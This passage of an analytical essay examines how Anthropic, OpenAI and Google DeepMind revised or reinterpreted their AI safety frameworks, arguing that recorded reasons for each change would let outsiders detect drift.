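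The same argument casts doubt on some of the company's earlier statements. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its judgement that the model had not crossed the threshold may have been right. But by the company's own account, its rules had given it an incentive to reach that conclusion.

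The argument about competitors can also be tested. Williams and Freund replied that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation that binds everyone. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei did propose legislation, including limits on the pace of development. He also announced a pause in releases that apparently didn't depend on competitors pausing too.

Holding back releases is a smaller step than "stopping or pausing AI development", which Amodei still called infeasible and undesirable, so this may not be a reversal of the February argument. Under the policy, Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and it may pause in other circumstances. Outsiders could judge the pause better if they knew whether Anthropic believed it had such a lead or was acting for some other reason.

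### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard drift is to recognise when a company revises a definition several times.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
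| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling must be in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is far faster than it would be without AI |

The April change matters more than it seems to. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without producing a gain close to that size. Anthropic presented the change as mostly a clarification, though it wrote in the log that this "involves some substantive changes".

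The July change made the threshold harder to cross in at least one situation, and Anthropic recorded its reason in the log. The company wanted to detect the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. If progress is steady because AI's help is offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the company expects it to stay steady. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that other causes will keep slowing progress, and outsiders can track whether they do.

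Anthropic reached an awkward conclusion despite the series of looser or narrower definitions. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company declared in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to a document published a day earlier, its newest model did not meet the threshold. Because the filing gave the basis for the declaration, readers can see that the two statements are compatible, and that the July wording covers progress the company "expects" as well as progress it observes.

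The declaration may also lead to a dispute over wording. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, but the company's finding was about the pace of its research, not about any particular model. Whether the review is now required depends on the purpose of the rule, which a record of the reasons behind it could help to establish.

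Some of the reasons in the log are too vague for this kind of analysis. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That wording doesn't show whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. Fuller reasons don't guarantee better conclusions, either. Reviewing the August Risk Report, thezvi complained that it conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

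### Fewer readers for the full reports

Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted Risk Reports. In July 2026 Anthropic changed this to at least 200 employees. It said that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely.

The reason is plausible, particularly for a company that worries about spies. But the policy points out that employees who see the full report can object if the public version leaves out too much, and such objections could help bring about an outside review. The change left fewer people able to object, and the company decides who they are. An assessor with access to both versions could test the stated reason by looking at what the other staff no longer see. The reason would hold up if most of that material were technical detail that would help a thief or a competitor, but not if much of it were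 merely embarrassing.

The same update required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version. The update therefore made the reports less open to employees but slightly more open to everyone else, which a single judgment about whether the policy had become "weaker" would not show.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, on the grounds that its usage rules and its guidelines for models' behaviour dealt with it better. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Acknowledging the decision publicly would help outsiders detect drift,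 because they would otherwise have to guess when OpenAI was using the exception.

The framework came with a list of changes, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the list left one out. The earlier version had called for safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The new one required these tests only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. As with Anthropic's escape clause, a critic found the change by comparing the texts and had no stated reason to assess.

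In February 2026, a dispute arose over what an unchanged rule meant. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, which OpenAI had not put in place. California's SB 53 had just made it illegal for large developers to break their own published frameworks.

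OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported the California law, told Fortune that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Comparing versions of the framework doesn't help here because the text didn't change, but a note from April 2025 explaining why it required the safeguards would have helped. OpenAI's reading would have been hard to dispute if the recorded reason was that a model skilled at hacking is dangerous only when it can also work alone for days. If the reason was that hacking skill alone makes a model dangerous, the note would have shown that the company was reinterpreting its own rule. Without such a note, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its 2026 explanation was the original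 intention or was devised later, when the company needed it.

The explanation also let critics examine whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this and had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. So the company had avoided one safeguard by citing an ability that it could not measure directly.

Disputes like this one will probably recur, because every framework needs somebody to interpret it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy doesn't require the officer to publish those calls. A dated list of them, with a sentence or two of reasons for each, would take little time to keep. It would show whether a rule's meaning had shifted through a series of small decisions, as the meaning of "acceptable" erosion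 did at NASA.

### Google DeepMind's recommendations and an "experimental" release

Google DeepMind made a similar change a year before Anthropic did, and it attracted much less attention. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that DeepMind's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, since one company's precautions would do little to protect society if its competitors took none. Whenever DeepMind leaves out a recommended safeguard, an outsider can test this reason by asking which competitor had failed to adopt it. The reason would be easier to check if DeepMind had to name that competitor in writing.

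A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety information it had promised to publish for important new models. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as experimental. Google published a short document on the model's safety about three weeks after the release. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul.

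Google had not changed the wording of any promise, so comparing versions would have found nothing. Outsiders could judge the delay because Google had given a reason for it, which was that the model was "experimental". That word suggests a limited trial, but within a week Google had made the model available free to all users of its Gemini app.
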